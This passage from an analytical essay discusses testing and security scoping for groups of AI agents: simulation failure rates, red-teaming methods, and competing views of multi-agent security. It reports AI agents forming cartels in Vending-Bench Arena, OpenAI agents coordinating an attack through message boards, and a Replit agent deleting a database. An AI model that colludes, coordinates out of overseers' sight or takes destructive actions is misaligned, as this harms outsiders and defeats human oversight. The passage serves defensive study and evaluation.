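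Testing agents on one prompt at a time would also miss the conflict, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it and the others have already done. Reid and colleagues suggest varying the number of agents to look for tipping points, such as the addition of a twenty-first booking agent.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the server agents failed in 2% of simulated surges and the team chose a factor of five, it would plan for a 10% failure rate. Choosing the factor is difficult because there is no standard value. The method also doesn't work if the simulation produces no failures, because five times zero is zero. A team with 300 runs and no failures could start from 1% instead, since a true failure rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Multiplying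 1% by five would then give a planning figure of 5%.

Rare failures call for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately create difficult conditions. Reid and colleagues propose giving agents contradictory goals, withholding information from some of them, interrupting their tools and inserting a faulty agent. Suppose the company had fixed the server conflict by telling the cost agent to ignore new servers for five minutes. A red team that slowed the network until servers took eight minutes to start would bring the failure back.

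Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest testing a group of agents with missing information and random interruptions, in addition to the delayed and corrupted messages used in chaos engineering. They also propose measuring how many tasks the group completes, how long it takes and how much the agents need to communicate.

Those measures could reward collusion. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt cite Vending-Bench as a test of cooperation towards a shared goal, but in the Arena version, some agents cooperated by forming cartels. A group test therefore also needs to measure effects on customers and other outsiders.

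### Whether the tests predict deployment

There is little direct evidence that group tests predict how agents behave in deployment. None of the studies discussed so far compares a group's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in real use. Reid and colleagues call simulation possibly the best tool available before deployment, but conclude that testing at that stage cannot justify confident assurances. Agents may behave differently over longer periods or with more tools, and a small change to a prompt can alter the behaviour of the whole group.

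OpenAI's incident provides some indirect evidence. The messages agents left for one another during training in May were a useful warning of the message boards in July. But this was a single case, and it all took place in OpenAI's own training and testing systems.

A company could gather better evidence by recording its predictions before launch. If it expected the server agents to fail in 2% of traffic surges and then saw five failures in the first 30 surges, it would know that its simulation was badly wrong. It would learn much less from seeing no failures in 30 surges, because that would happen about 21% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

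### Three views of what agent security includes

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue for the widest scope. In their paper, revised in April 2026, they call for multi-agent security to become its own field. They argue that cryptographers, game theorists and network scientists each study part of the problem, but that none of these disciplines covers hostile behaviour among agents that communicate in free-form language. The new field would study any threat that interaction creates or amplifies. It would cover anything that can affect a society of agents or be affected by one, including people and institutions.

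They also want researchers to anticipate threats that are possible but not yet common. An illustration in the paper shows two agents using a message board to coordinate against a person. A few months after the revision, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack through a message board. Unlike the agents in the illustration, they had no hidden backdoors and did not disguise their messages.

Ko and colleagues focus on agents that belong to different organisations. Four of their seven security challenges concern group behaviour:

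- Agents form temporary teams with members that nobody has vetted.
- Agents collude, and a ban on all collusion would also prevent useful cooperation.
- Agents put their owners' interests ahead of the shared task.
- Agents that learn from one another drift towards a distorted goal.

The other three concern tracing data, controlling how information crosses organisational boundaries, and keeping it confidential and intact. Ko and colleagues argue that ordinary threat modelling falls short because it assumes a fixed set of components. Several of the group problems can arise by accident, though the paper often illustrates them with an attacker. Ko and colleagues urge the field to pause large-scale deployment until defences exist for all seven, which is a strong demand because their paper relies on plausible scenarios.

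The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, takes a narrower view. It treats misaligned agent actions as a central security risk, whether they result from an attack, bad instructions or accumulated errors. The brief concentrates on attacks but notes that many of the same safeguards could prevent accidents. It also calls for tests of agents' reliability when nobody is attacking them.

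However, the Forum defines misaligned actions as those outside an agent's intended scope. The Replit agent that deleted a database fits that definition. The cost agent, whose job is to shut down idle servers, does not, and neither do the booking or pricing agents. The Forum's position therefore includes accidents in security but leaves out most harm from agents that work as intended.

NIST's 2026 request for information gathers views on agent security and does not set a standard. The slides by Sotiropoulos on NIST's website present OWASP's list, but they do not show that NIST has adopted it. NIST's older guide to risk assessment already allows for accidental causes, so including them for agents would be consistent with its past practice.

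### The case for a narrower scope

One objection to a wider scope is that security teams would have no way to test for some of the new categories. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves warn that harmful coordination may look the same as harmless interaction, even to someone who can read every message. In that case, a security team could not tell whether it had prevented the threat.

Supporters can reply that other group harms are easy to test for. Anyone with the traffic figures can check whether the booking service is receiving more than 200 requests a second, or whether the website has enough working servers. That justifies adding hazards with a measurable limit, but not tacit collusion in a live market, where nobody knows exactly what the competitive price would be.

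A wider scope could also distract teams from more urgent work. Zhang and colleagues found no public OpenClaw configurations with the critical controls switched on, so many owners have yet to deal with ordinary attacks. Accidental failures and attacks are also hard to rank together. Suppose an exchange that causes a serious failure occurs by chance once in a million interactions between agents. A company whose agents interact 1,000 times a day would see the failure about once every three years, but an attacker who discovered the exchange could cause it the same day.

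This is a good reason to estimate the likelihood of accidents and attacks separately, but it doesn't require separate defences. Shared quotas and human approval work against both. Covering accidents takes little extra work when a control already exists for attacks, but much more when it requires something like a price-monitoring system, which would do little to stop an intruder.

The hardest objection to answer is that other people are already responsible for many of these harms. Reliability engineers can resolve the conflict between the server agents, and competition authorities can investigate petrol prices. A security team has no power over a rival's prices and usually no access to the rival's data. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues even include political trade-offs between social welfare and economic growth, which no company's security team has a mandate to settle.

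But a team often has to respond before anyone knows what kind of problem it faces, as with the manufacturer's inflated forecast. Security teams also deal with some unintended harm already. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's definition of an insider threat includes people who unintentionally damage an organisation's systems or data.

A security team can therefore watch for a hazard and pass it on without being responsible for fixing it. If it noticed the website's servers repeatedly starting and stopping, it could check for an intruder and then hand the problem to the reliability engineers. This works only if the team knows which patterns to report and to whom. When OpenAI's responders found the message board in June, they had no rule for escalating cases of coordination between agents.
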